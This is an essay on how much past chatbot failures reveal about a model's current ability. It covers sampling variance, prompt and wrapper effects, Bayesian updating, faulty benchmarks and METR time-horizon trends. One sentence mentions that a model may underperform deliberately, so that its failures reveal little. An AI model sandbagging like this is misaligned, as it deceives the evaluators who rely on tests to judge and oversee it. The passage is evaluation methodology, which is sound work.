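# Past failures of language models as evidence about what they can do now, and how often to retest

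## What exactly failed when a language model failed?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are products built on one. Many people have seen a chatbot get a task wrong and treated the result as a fact about AI for months afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this habit in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. He described one group who had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, often the year before, and still based their opinion of AI on the silly mistakes they saw there. A second group used the newest models for programming, mathematics and research, and had watched them get dramatically better. He thought the two groups were talking past each other.

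Karpathy is not a neutral party. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects* that he joined Anthropic a month later, and Anthropic sells one of the coding products the second group uses. He had also been less impressed earlier. In October 2025 he judged AI agents (models that run code, search the web and operate software with little supervision) to be far from reliable, according to Fortune (2025). He saw big gains where a computer can check the answer automatically, as in code and mathematics, and much smaller ones in everyday advice or writing, so he was not claiming that every old failure is obsolete.

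Picking up the remark about voice mode, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. He thought this was not obvious to many people, and said that an AI you can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one available. His evidence was that voice mode gave April 2024 when asked for its knowledge cutoff. A model's output about its own cutoff is weak evidence, but if Willison was right, someone who judged AI by talking to ChatGPT in April 2026 was judging technology about two years old.

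### What stands between a question and an answer

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model is good at continuing text. When a user sends a prompt, the model uses the weights to compute a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely fragments. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, and an early fragment can matter a great deal because all later text has to continue from it.

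Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running every test task several times because a model's answers can vary between runs. Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, did this in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He used a question that had gone viral in early 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich asked each model once and then ten more times. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong the first time but right in six of the next ten runs. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong in all ten later runs.

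A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of trained weights, ideally with a dated label, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 for one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Almost all ordinary users reach the model through a wrapper, which is everything between them and the model. The wrapper includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the product's maker places before every conversation), tools such as web search, memory of earlier chats, rules that route a request to one model or another, usage limits and the interface. The harness is the part of the wrapper that gives the model a task, runs its tools and manages how much text is in the model's context. A configuration is the combination of model version, wrapper, settings and prompt in use on a given date.

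A person who reports that "ChatGPT voice" failed at something hasn't identified which model or settings they used. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the old voice model, though the old voice mode remained available. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), free users now get a smaller default model than paying users, there is a choice of reasoning levels, and hard questions go to a separate model, GPT-5.5, in the background. Willison (2026), who had used the new version for some weeks, found it very impressive, so his warning about voice mode went out of date in three months.

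### Causes of one bad answer

Suppose an office worker uploads two spreadsheets, a bank statement and her firm's ledger, and asks a chatbot to list every payment that appears in only one of them. The list omits several payments. Any of the following could be the cause.

| Part | What may have gone wrong | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model is poor at matching long lists | Give the same files and prompt to another model version |
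| Reasoning setting | The product replied at once, without intermediate steps | Select longer reasoning |
| Missing tool | The model could not run code and had to compare rows by reading them | Use a product that runs code |
| Truncated file | Only the first few hundred rows reached the model | Ask for the last row of each sheet |
| System prompt | A hidden instruction demanded short answers | Send the request without a system prompt, through the developer interface |
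| User's prompt | She did not mention that the two books may date a payment differently | State the matching rule |
| Chance | The draw was unlucky | Repeat the request in a new conversation |
| Marking | The payments were in the list under other names | Go through the list by hand |

Most of these have turned up in published tests. xAI offers its model Grok-4-1 with and without reasoning. When Wunderlich tested both versions on the car-wash question, the one with reasoning answered correctly eight times out of ten, and the one without reasoning never did. Engineers at Anthropic describe a coding test in which the machine ran out of memory during installation, before the model had produced any code for the task. A scoreboard shows this like any other failure, even though it isn't evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of programming.

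*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a wrong answer that did not come from a language model. In March 2026, a job-interview coaching program that Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, works on got the car-wash question wrong because of a bug in how it compared text. The program treated strings of equal length as near-identical, so it matched "should i walk or drive" to "tell me about yourself" and gave a stored reply. Once the bug was fixed, the question reached the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also got it wrong by answering "walk".

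Jo traced this second failure to the system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines over months of development. Some of those lines pushed the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. Under that prompt, the model got the question right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Under a ten-line prompt with the same reasoning steps, it was right in all 100 tries. Jo tested only one question and one long prompt, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other products. But the case does show that a failure can have a cause other than the first plausible one, and that someone who stops looking there may fix the wrong thing.

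Marking deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. An earlier study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), first marked answers with a script that looked for the words "walk" and "drive". The script classed every answer that discussed both options as ambiguous, so every condition scored 0%. One of those conditions scored 20 out of 20 after Jo wrote a better script. Professional benchmarks have marking errors too. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 78% to 95% after the benchmark's maintainers corrected the marking of eight tasks and dropped one that nobody could reproduce any more. The same model had scored 42% in the maintainers' own, older harness. According to Anthropic, one of the marking faults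 was a rule that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991.

### Four claims that people run together

After the spreadsheet episode the office worker might say any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. This try failed.
2. This configuration usually fails at the task.
3. This model cannot do the task.
4. AI cannot do the task.

Even to establish that an attempt failed, we need a correct answer to compare the reply with, fair marking, and some assurance that the model received the whole task and produced the reply itself. Jo's stored answer would not have met these conditions.

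Showing that the configuration usually fails requires repeating the request in fresh conversations with nothing changed, and preferably trying other tasks of the same kind. Repeating the request measures the success rate, the share of independent tries that come out right. Generalising from GLM-4.7's single wrong answer would have led to a false conclusion, as would generalising from Sonar's single right one. Ten failures in a row are much better evidence, but a very long run of failures may mean that the task itself is broken. Anthropic warns that this is the usual explanation when a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) fails a task 100 times out of 100. Anthropic sells such models and has an interest in that reading, but the CORE-Bench corrections support it in at least some cases.

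The claim that a model cannot do a task is a claim about its weights, so testing it means keeping the weights fixed and trying better prompts, tools, more reasoning time and more attempts. Researchers call this elicitation. Wunderlich did not do this. In his ten-run test, 33 of the 53 models never answered correctly, and he concluded that the correct answer was not accessible to them, although one of them, Sonar, had given it in the single-run test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the 33. In Jo's test it got 0 of 20 right without a system prompt, but 17 of 20 with a short prompt telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result. That prompt does not mention cars. The sample is small, but 17 correct answers are enough to show that the model could answer the question.

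Not all help counts as elicitation. A prompt that states the answer, for example, tests little except reading. Nobody can try every prompt and every tool, so "this model cannot" always means "this model did not, under the configurations someone tried". How much weight that claim deserves depends on how hard they tried and whether they changed the model and the wrapper separately.

To support the claim "AI cannot do it", one would need failures from the strongest models available, each with serious elicitation. Because the claim has no date, it also requires some reason to expect that later models will fail. One reliable success by any system refutes it. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* recounts that when the car-wash failures spread, sceptics took them as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. Yet five of the models in Wunderlich's test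 were right ten times out of ten, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

Even the list of exceptions depends on how the models are tested. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the probabilities that seven models assign to the two answers, and six of them lean towards walking. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favours driving in all six wordings of the question. Wunderlich used his own wording and answer format, and got the right answer from a model of the same name once in ten tries.

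Success on one famous question is also weak evidence that a model can answer similar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the five models with a perfect record on the car wash question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions with a similar trap. Each includes numbers that could prompt a calculation, but the plan it describes is physically impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Opus 4.6 avoided the trap in 44.5% of them, and Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models, in 54.8%. These percentages exaggerate the trouble an ordinary user would meet, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, but they still show that Opus 4.6 had not overcome the weakness.

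### Ability, and performance on the day

The four claims depend on an old distinction from the testing of people, between performance, which is what the model produced on one occasion, and ability, which is what it could produce under suitable conditions. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the car-wash question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% chose to drive. We wouldn't conclude from this that the other 28.5% are unable to work out what a car wash is for.

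Wu and colleagues took answers in which a model had noticed the obstacle but gone along with the impossible plan anyway, and questioned the model again in other ways. When they asked about the fact alone, without the surrounding task, each of the four models they tried answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. They conclude that the fault lies in elicitation, not competence.

This experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It repeated only the questions where the model had already mentioned the obstacle, which is where we would most expect it to have the knowledge. It left out the answers that never mentioned the obstacle, and these were more numerous for most of the twelve models. Another test in the same paper gives better support. On the full set of questions, a general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised the scores of both models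 tested. Probably a good share of the failures were failures of performance, but how large a share is still unknown.

"Can" can also mean either doing something at least once or doing it every time. Suppose GLM-4.7's six out of ten reflects a true success rate of 60%. The chance of at least one right answer in three tries is 1 − 0.4³, about 94%. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, about 22%. A programmer who can test three attempts and keep the one that works will say that the model can do it. The office worker, who would have to redo the reconciliation by hand to find out which list was correct, has good reason to say that it can't. She may also have access to only one configuration, in which case only its performance matters to her this month.

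A success is therefore stronger evidence about ability than a failure. A success shows that the model has the ability, unless it was a lucky guess (flipping a coin would give the right answer to the car wash question half the time). A failure leaves open whether the model has the ability, and how much it should lower anyone's estimate is a question of probability.

Suppose the failed reconciliation happened last autumn, and the office worker has matched her payments by hand ever since. She needs to work out what the failure showed at the time about that configuration and the model inside it, and what it shows now, when the product may have the same name but a new model, new tools and new hidden instructions.

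## How much does a failure say about the system that was tested?

The office worker has one failed reconciliation and wants to know how far it should lower her confidence that the model can do the job. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives an answer if she can supply three numbers. They are the probability she gave to the model being able before the test (the prior), the probability of a failure if the model is able, and the probability of a failure if it is unable. With A for "the model is able" and F for "the try failed", the rule is:

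P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)]

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is easier to use with odds. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(F | A) / P(F | not A). If the ratio is 1, a failure was equally likely whether or not the model is able, so she learns nothing from it. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the model is unable.

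Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the model can do the task, which is odds of 1 to 1. If it can, it succeeds on 70% of tries with a good prompt and 10% with a poor one. She can't tell whether her prompt is good, but 60% of the prompts people write for this task are. If the model can't do the task, it never succeeds. I made up these numbers to show how the calculation works.

An able model then succeeds on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of tries and fails on the other 54%. An unable model always fails. The likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore 0.54, and one failure lowers the probability that the model is able from 50% to about 35%. A single success would have raised it to 100%, because in this example an unable model never succeeds.

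The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was before the test. A colleague who was 90% sure the system could do the task should still be about 83% sure after one failure, and one who was 10% sure should drop to just under 6%. They can disagree this much without either of them making a mistake.

### Failures that share a cause

Suppose she sends the same prompt four more times and gets four more failures. An able model would fail all five times with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, if her prompt is good, and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if it is poor. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives an able model about a 24% chance of failing all five times, and the probability that the model is able falls to about 19%.

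Now suppose that five colleagues each write a prompt without seeing the others'. An able model fails all five with probability 0.54⁵, or 4.6%. If the tested model fails all five, the probability that it is able falls to about 4%.

| Failures in a row | Same prompt every time | A new, independently written prompt each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 24% | 14% |
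| 5 | 19% | 4% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.2% |

The columns diverge because repeating a prompt soon provides little evidence about the model and mostly confirms that the prompt is poor. After a few failures, it is very unlikely that the model is able and the prompt is good. The likely explanations are that the model is unable, or that it is able but the prompt is poor, in which case it would fail the next try 90% of the time. Each further failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, compared with 0.54 for a failure with a fresh prompt. She would need about twenty failures with one prompt to learn as much as she would from five with different prompts. If poor prompts never worked, the probability that the model is able would settle near 29%, however many times she repeated hers.

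Failures can share causes other than the prompt. If all five colleagues upload the same truncated file, their five failures have one cause. Five prompts by one author are also likely to share that author's misunderstanding of the task. The 4% is therefore a best case, and most real sets of failures fall somewhere between the two columns.

### The rule of three

If n independent tries all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use this shortcut, called the rule of three, to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that has not appeared in a trial.

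If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were above this bound, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is 26% after ten failures, 14% after twenty, and about 3% after a hundred. The shortcut 3/n is slightly cautious, giving 30% after ten.

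Even after ten failures, a model's true success rate could be well above zero. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten tries about 35% of the time, so it is less odd that Sonar answered the car-wash question correctly once and then got it wrong ten times.

The bound also applies only to the configuration that produced the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 straight failures in Jo's experiment suggest a success rate below 14% without a system prompt, but they don't bound its success rate with the short prompt, where it usually answered correctly.

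### How much tries and prompts matter

The worked example assumes that results vary a good deal between tries and between prompts. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of variation in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model every question 100 times under each of four prompts. Both models date from summer 2024 and are far behind the best ones now, so their scores matter less than how much those scores varied.

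With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered nearly half of the questions correctly in most of its 100 tries, but only about 30% correctly in all 100. This happened at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model choose the most likely token every time. On the questions it usually but not always got right, someone who tried only once could easily have recorded a failure.

Meincke and colleagues also compared a prompt that began "Please answer the following question" with one that began "I order you to answer the following question". The two wordings differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all 198 questions, the differences nearly cancelled out. Those two questions had the largest gaps, so a typical gap is smaller, but gaps of that size over 100 tries each are much too large to be chance.

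So a researcher who compares models by their average scores can probably ignore politeness. The office worker can't ignore it as safely, because her one task might be one of the sensitive ones. She also can't know in advance which wording would suit it.

Some later work has found small or inconsistent average effects from popular prompting tricks. Knowledge at Wharton describes a test by the same research group that told six models to act as experts. This did not consistently improve accuracy on graduate-level questions and sometimes made the answers worse. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tests system prompts that give the model a scientific profession. On 280 questions, the difference from the baseline was +1.8 percentage points in the first run, 0.0 in the next and +0.4 in the last. Someone who had done only the first run might have reported an improvement.

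Prompts that change how a model works through a problem have a better record than prompts that change its tone or the role it is told to play. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) demonstrated prompts that made a model break a problem into parts before answering. The best-known version, called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, adds "let's think step by step" to the question without any worked examples. This can help because the model's intermediate results become part of the text it continues from. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) uses the claim that this phrase improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks as its example of a falsifiable claim about prompting.

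The phrase never fixed every kind of error. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), step-by-step instructions reduced ChatGPT's wrong statements and computations on olympiad problems, but increased its errors of logic and raised its average rating only slightly. Many newer models produce intermediate steps without being asked, and Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* lists a later report titled *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. A tester who adds the phrase to a prompt today therefore does less to elicit a model's abilities than one who added it in 2022.

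A model that fails a problem once may also solve it on a later try. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real programming problems with one try each. When the model had 250 tries at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any try worked, the share rose to 56%. A tester who stopped after one try would have recorded failures on many problems that the model could solve.

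The other 44% of problems went unsolved in all 250 tries. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance of success on each try, about 97% would have been solved within twenty tries and practically all within 250, so the chance must have differed enormously from one problem to the next. By the rule of three, a problem that went unsolved in 250 independent tries had a success rate below about 1.2% in that configuration. For practical purposes that configuration could not solve it, but the failures don't show whether the cause was the model, the prompt or the problem.

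### When the test is wrong

OpenAI ran into this last possibility with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports. A model receives the report and the code, and passes if the change it proposes satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, and three experts had reviewed each problem.

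OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. Of all 138, 35.5% had hidden tests that required implementation details a correct solution did not need, 18.8% had hidden tests that checked for features the problem description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

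One task was to make a program use Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that named its function something else would fail. Another task came from a code change that had fixed three bugs. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. Changing the prompt or repeating the test would not make tasks like these a fair measure of a model.

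Such faults lower the scores of the models OpenAI sells, so it has some interest in finding them, but it was also criticising a benchmark it had built and promoted. Its examples are easy to check against the published code. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark, and I think this is the more important caution.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found about 82 faulty, which is 16% of the full set. Faulty problems make up a larger share of the failures as models solve the sound ones.

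Suppose, in the worked example, there is a 16% chance that the test would reject any answer. Five failures with independently written prompts then lower the probability that the model can do the task to about 17%, rather than the earlier 4%. More failures hardly help, since even an endless run would leave it near 14%. At that point the tester learns more from reading the marking rule than from running the model again.

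The audit also found misleading successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning text included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, which means it had been trained on those tasks.

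OpenAI recommended that developers move to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that benchmark and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken too.

### Can failures show that an ability is absent?

Gwern Branwen (2020), an essayist and early user of OpenAI's GPT-3, told other users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reasoned that an answer depends on the prompt and the settings as well as the weights. If any prompt produces a correct answer, the model must have had the knowledge. If a prompt fails, another might have worked, and nobody can try them all. He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

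That last claim is one enthusiastic user's recollection, with no count of the tasks or the attempts each one took. Even without it, no finite number of failures can strictly prove that every possible prompt would fail.

But evidence can be strong without being proof. *Epigrams*, Gwern's list of sayings, includes both the sampling maxim and "Absence of evidence is evidence of absence," and the two are compatible. If an able model is more likely to succeed than an unable one, a failure must lower the probability that the model is able, even if only slightly. A commenter on the statistics blog StatsChat (2013) made the general point that missing evidence is neutral only under rather strange assumptions, though sometimes it supports absence only a little.

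The maxim's claim about presence also needs qualifying. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. Given enough tries, it will produce the right answer to any question, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. They also imagine telling a model to reply "57" to the next message, whatever it is, and then asking for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. The GPT-5.2 successes are a less artificial case of the same problem.

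The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a definition of ability that deals with both lucky successes and misleading failures. A model has an ability if, under some set of conditions (prompt, sampling settings and so on), it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By "tries" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, not that the model has intentions. If the task is a sum, for example, the answer should change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does.

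To apply the definition, a tester runs many examples of a task under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task, and checks how often the rest are right. The model counts as able to do the task if it is reliable under at least one set of conditions, and as unable otherwise.

So their method does allow a negative verdict, which Gwern's maxim seems to rule out. But the definition covers every possible set of conditions, and a tester can try only some of them. A verdict of "not able" is therefore an inference from a sample, and one better prompt could overturn it.

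The strength of this inference depends on how rare good prompts are, which is what the two sides really disagree about. In the worked example, 60% of prompts were good, so five independent failures were strong evidence. Suppose instead that only one prompt in twenty brings the ability out and the others never do. Five failures then lower the probability only from 50% to 46%, and lowering it to 4% would take almost 90 independently written prompts. Gwern's experience with GPT-3 suggests that good prompts were closer to this rare, at least for the tasks he tried.

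Current models are trained to follow instructions, and the small average effects of personas suggest that a clear request is now more often enough. If so, a failure with a clear prompt is stronger evidence today than it was in 2020. But relying heavily on this would be a mistake, because averages hide the 60-point swings on single questions and jumps like Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the car-wash question. The reply to Gwern is still correct when the failures come from different people, prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and someone has checked the marking. Those failures are real evidence of inability, and the chance that an untried prompt might work is not a good reason to dismiss them.

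Further training is a stronger test than trying more prompts. Harding and Sharadin note that if a model succeeds after a very small amount of further training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. By the same reasoning, a model that still fails after a serious attempt to train it is more likely to lack the ability than one that has only failed with prompts.

Refusals should be treated separately from other failures, because a model that declines to write a phishing email has not shown that it would write a bad one. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse usually leaves the underlying ability intact. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case even many varied failures can reveal little about what it can do.

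Much of this search is irrelevant to the office worker. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from one that a model has in a particular setting, where a user can change some conditions and not others. She can rewrite her request, choose longer reasoning and check that her whole file arrived, but she can't alter the product's system prompt or retrain the model. If five colleagues each write their own request, using complete files, and find by checking by hand that every list still omits payments, she has good reason to conclude that this product can't do her reconciliation as it stands, even if a researcher could get a correct list from the same weights.

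## How much does an old failure say about a newer model?

After the office worker's five failures with one prompt, the probability that the model could do her reconciliation was 19%. A year later, the product's maker may have replaced the model. Her failures are still evidence about what the product can do, but weaker evidence than before, because the limitation that caused them may be gone.

Let P0 be the probability of ability after the old failures, so that 1 − P0 is the probability that the limitation was real. Suppose that limitations of this kind end at a constant hazard rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), so that the same fraction of the remaining ones disappears each month. The share that survives for t months is then e^(−λt). The system is still unable only if the limitation was real and has survived, which gives:

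P(able now) = 1 − (1 − P0) × e^(−λt)

Half-lives are easier to think about than hazard rates. If half of such limitations end within 12 months, the hazard rate λ is 0.693 ÷ 12, or about 0.058 a month. One year after the failures, the probability that the product can do her task is then 1 − 0.81 × 0.5, or about 60%.

| Time since the failures | Half-life 6 months | Half-life 12 months | Half-life 36 months |
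|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 months | 43% | 32% | 24% |
| 6 months | 60% | 43% | 28% |
| 12 months | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 24 months | 95% | 80% | 49% |

After a year, her estimate depends much more on the half-life than on how carefully she ran the original test. If five colleagues had each written their own prompt, her estimate would have started at 4%, and with a 12-month half-life it would now be 52% instead of 60%. Changing the half-life from 36 months to 6 raises the estimate from 36% to 80%.

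Time matters here only because models and products change. If a program still calls the same dated snapshot through the same wrapper, its old failures are as informative as on the day they happened. The formula also assumes that a system never loses an ability, which is not always true.

### Where the half-life comes from

λ has to come from comparable tasks, because a rate measured on competition mathematics says little about matching payments. Suppose the office worker's firm kept a list of twelve bookkeeping tasks that its chatbot had failed, tried them all again nine months later, and found that five now worked. Seven of the twelve limitations survived, so the half-life is 9 × 0.693 ÷ ln(12/7), or about 12 months.

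Twelve tasks is a very small sample, though. The 95% confidence interval for the share of limitations that ended runs from 15% to 72%, which puts the half-life between about 5 and 38 months. That range is wider than the one covered by the table above, and most people have fewer than twelve old failures to retest.

Some limitations also last longer than others. Suppose half of them have a half-life of 6 months and the other half 36 months, and she can't tell which kind hers is. The chance that it ends within the first year is 48%. If a thorough retest after that year finds the limitation still there, it is probably the longer-lasting kind (76%), and the chance that it ends in the second year is only 34%. So if the model fails the retest, she should lower her estimate of λ as well as her estimate of what the model can do.

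### How METR measures progress

The best-known measurements of the speed of progress come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program for testing share trades, takes a skilled person about eight hours.

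METR first had skilled people do most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. Finally it fitted this curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

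The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

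### How fast is the horizon doubling?

In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set of tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days.

The much-quoted doubling time of 89 days depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure. A reasonable round number is four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's earlier plot.

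AI performance has become harder to measure since then. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR now describes any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks.

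In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's numbers allowing for errors in the human timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for estimating λ, which depends more on the rate of progress than on the length of the horizons. But if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

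In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because some past doublings were easy, a forecast that treats all doublings as equal will overestimate progress on long tasks.

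These results may not apply to ordinary work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But success on the messier tasks had risen at a similar rate, which suggests that realism lowers models' success rates without slowing their improvement.

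The technology writer Ramez Naam also disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict. His 16-minute figure includes his own correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. Still, these are records of real work, and a λ for office work taken directly from METR's graph is probably too high.

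### Claude Opus 4.5, from 20% to 50%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how long models take to become reliable.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. The logistic curve is symmetrical around its 50% point, so the distance from 20% to 50% is also 3.4 doublings. If later models have curves of the same shape, tasks with a 20% success rate would reach 50% after about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 10 months if it doubles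 every 89 days. Going from 50% to 80% would take as long again.

Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, so a task with a 20% chance of success (odds of 1 to 4) has a 27% chance after one doubling. Someone who tries again after four months should therefore expect roughly what this curve predicts, which is hardly any improvement.

These figures are rough. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was only four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would cut the 14 months to between 8 and 10. The wide gap for Opus 4.5 may be partly noise, because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. The 20% point is even less certain because it falls at about 52 hours, longer than any task in the suite, so it is extrapolated. Fithian's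 result suggests a longer wait, because the stretch from 27 minutes to nearly 5 hours is almost exactly the one he found to be hard.

OpenAI has since published figures that allow a rough check. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Over those seven months, the Opus 4.5 curve would predict a rise to 38% if the doubling time were four months, and to 44% if it were 89 days. The pace is therefore plausible even on real work, although Naam drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same company's data by looking at 80% success over a shorter period. OpenAI was also measuring its own product, and its researchers presumably gave the agents different tasks in October than in March.

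### A pool of tasks and a single task

The office worker's reconciliation may not climb steadily from 20% to 50%, because METR's curve describes a pool of many tasks and a single task can behave quite differently.

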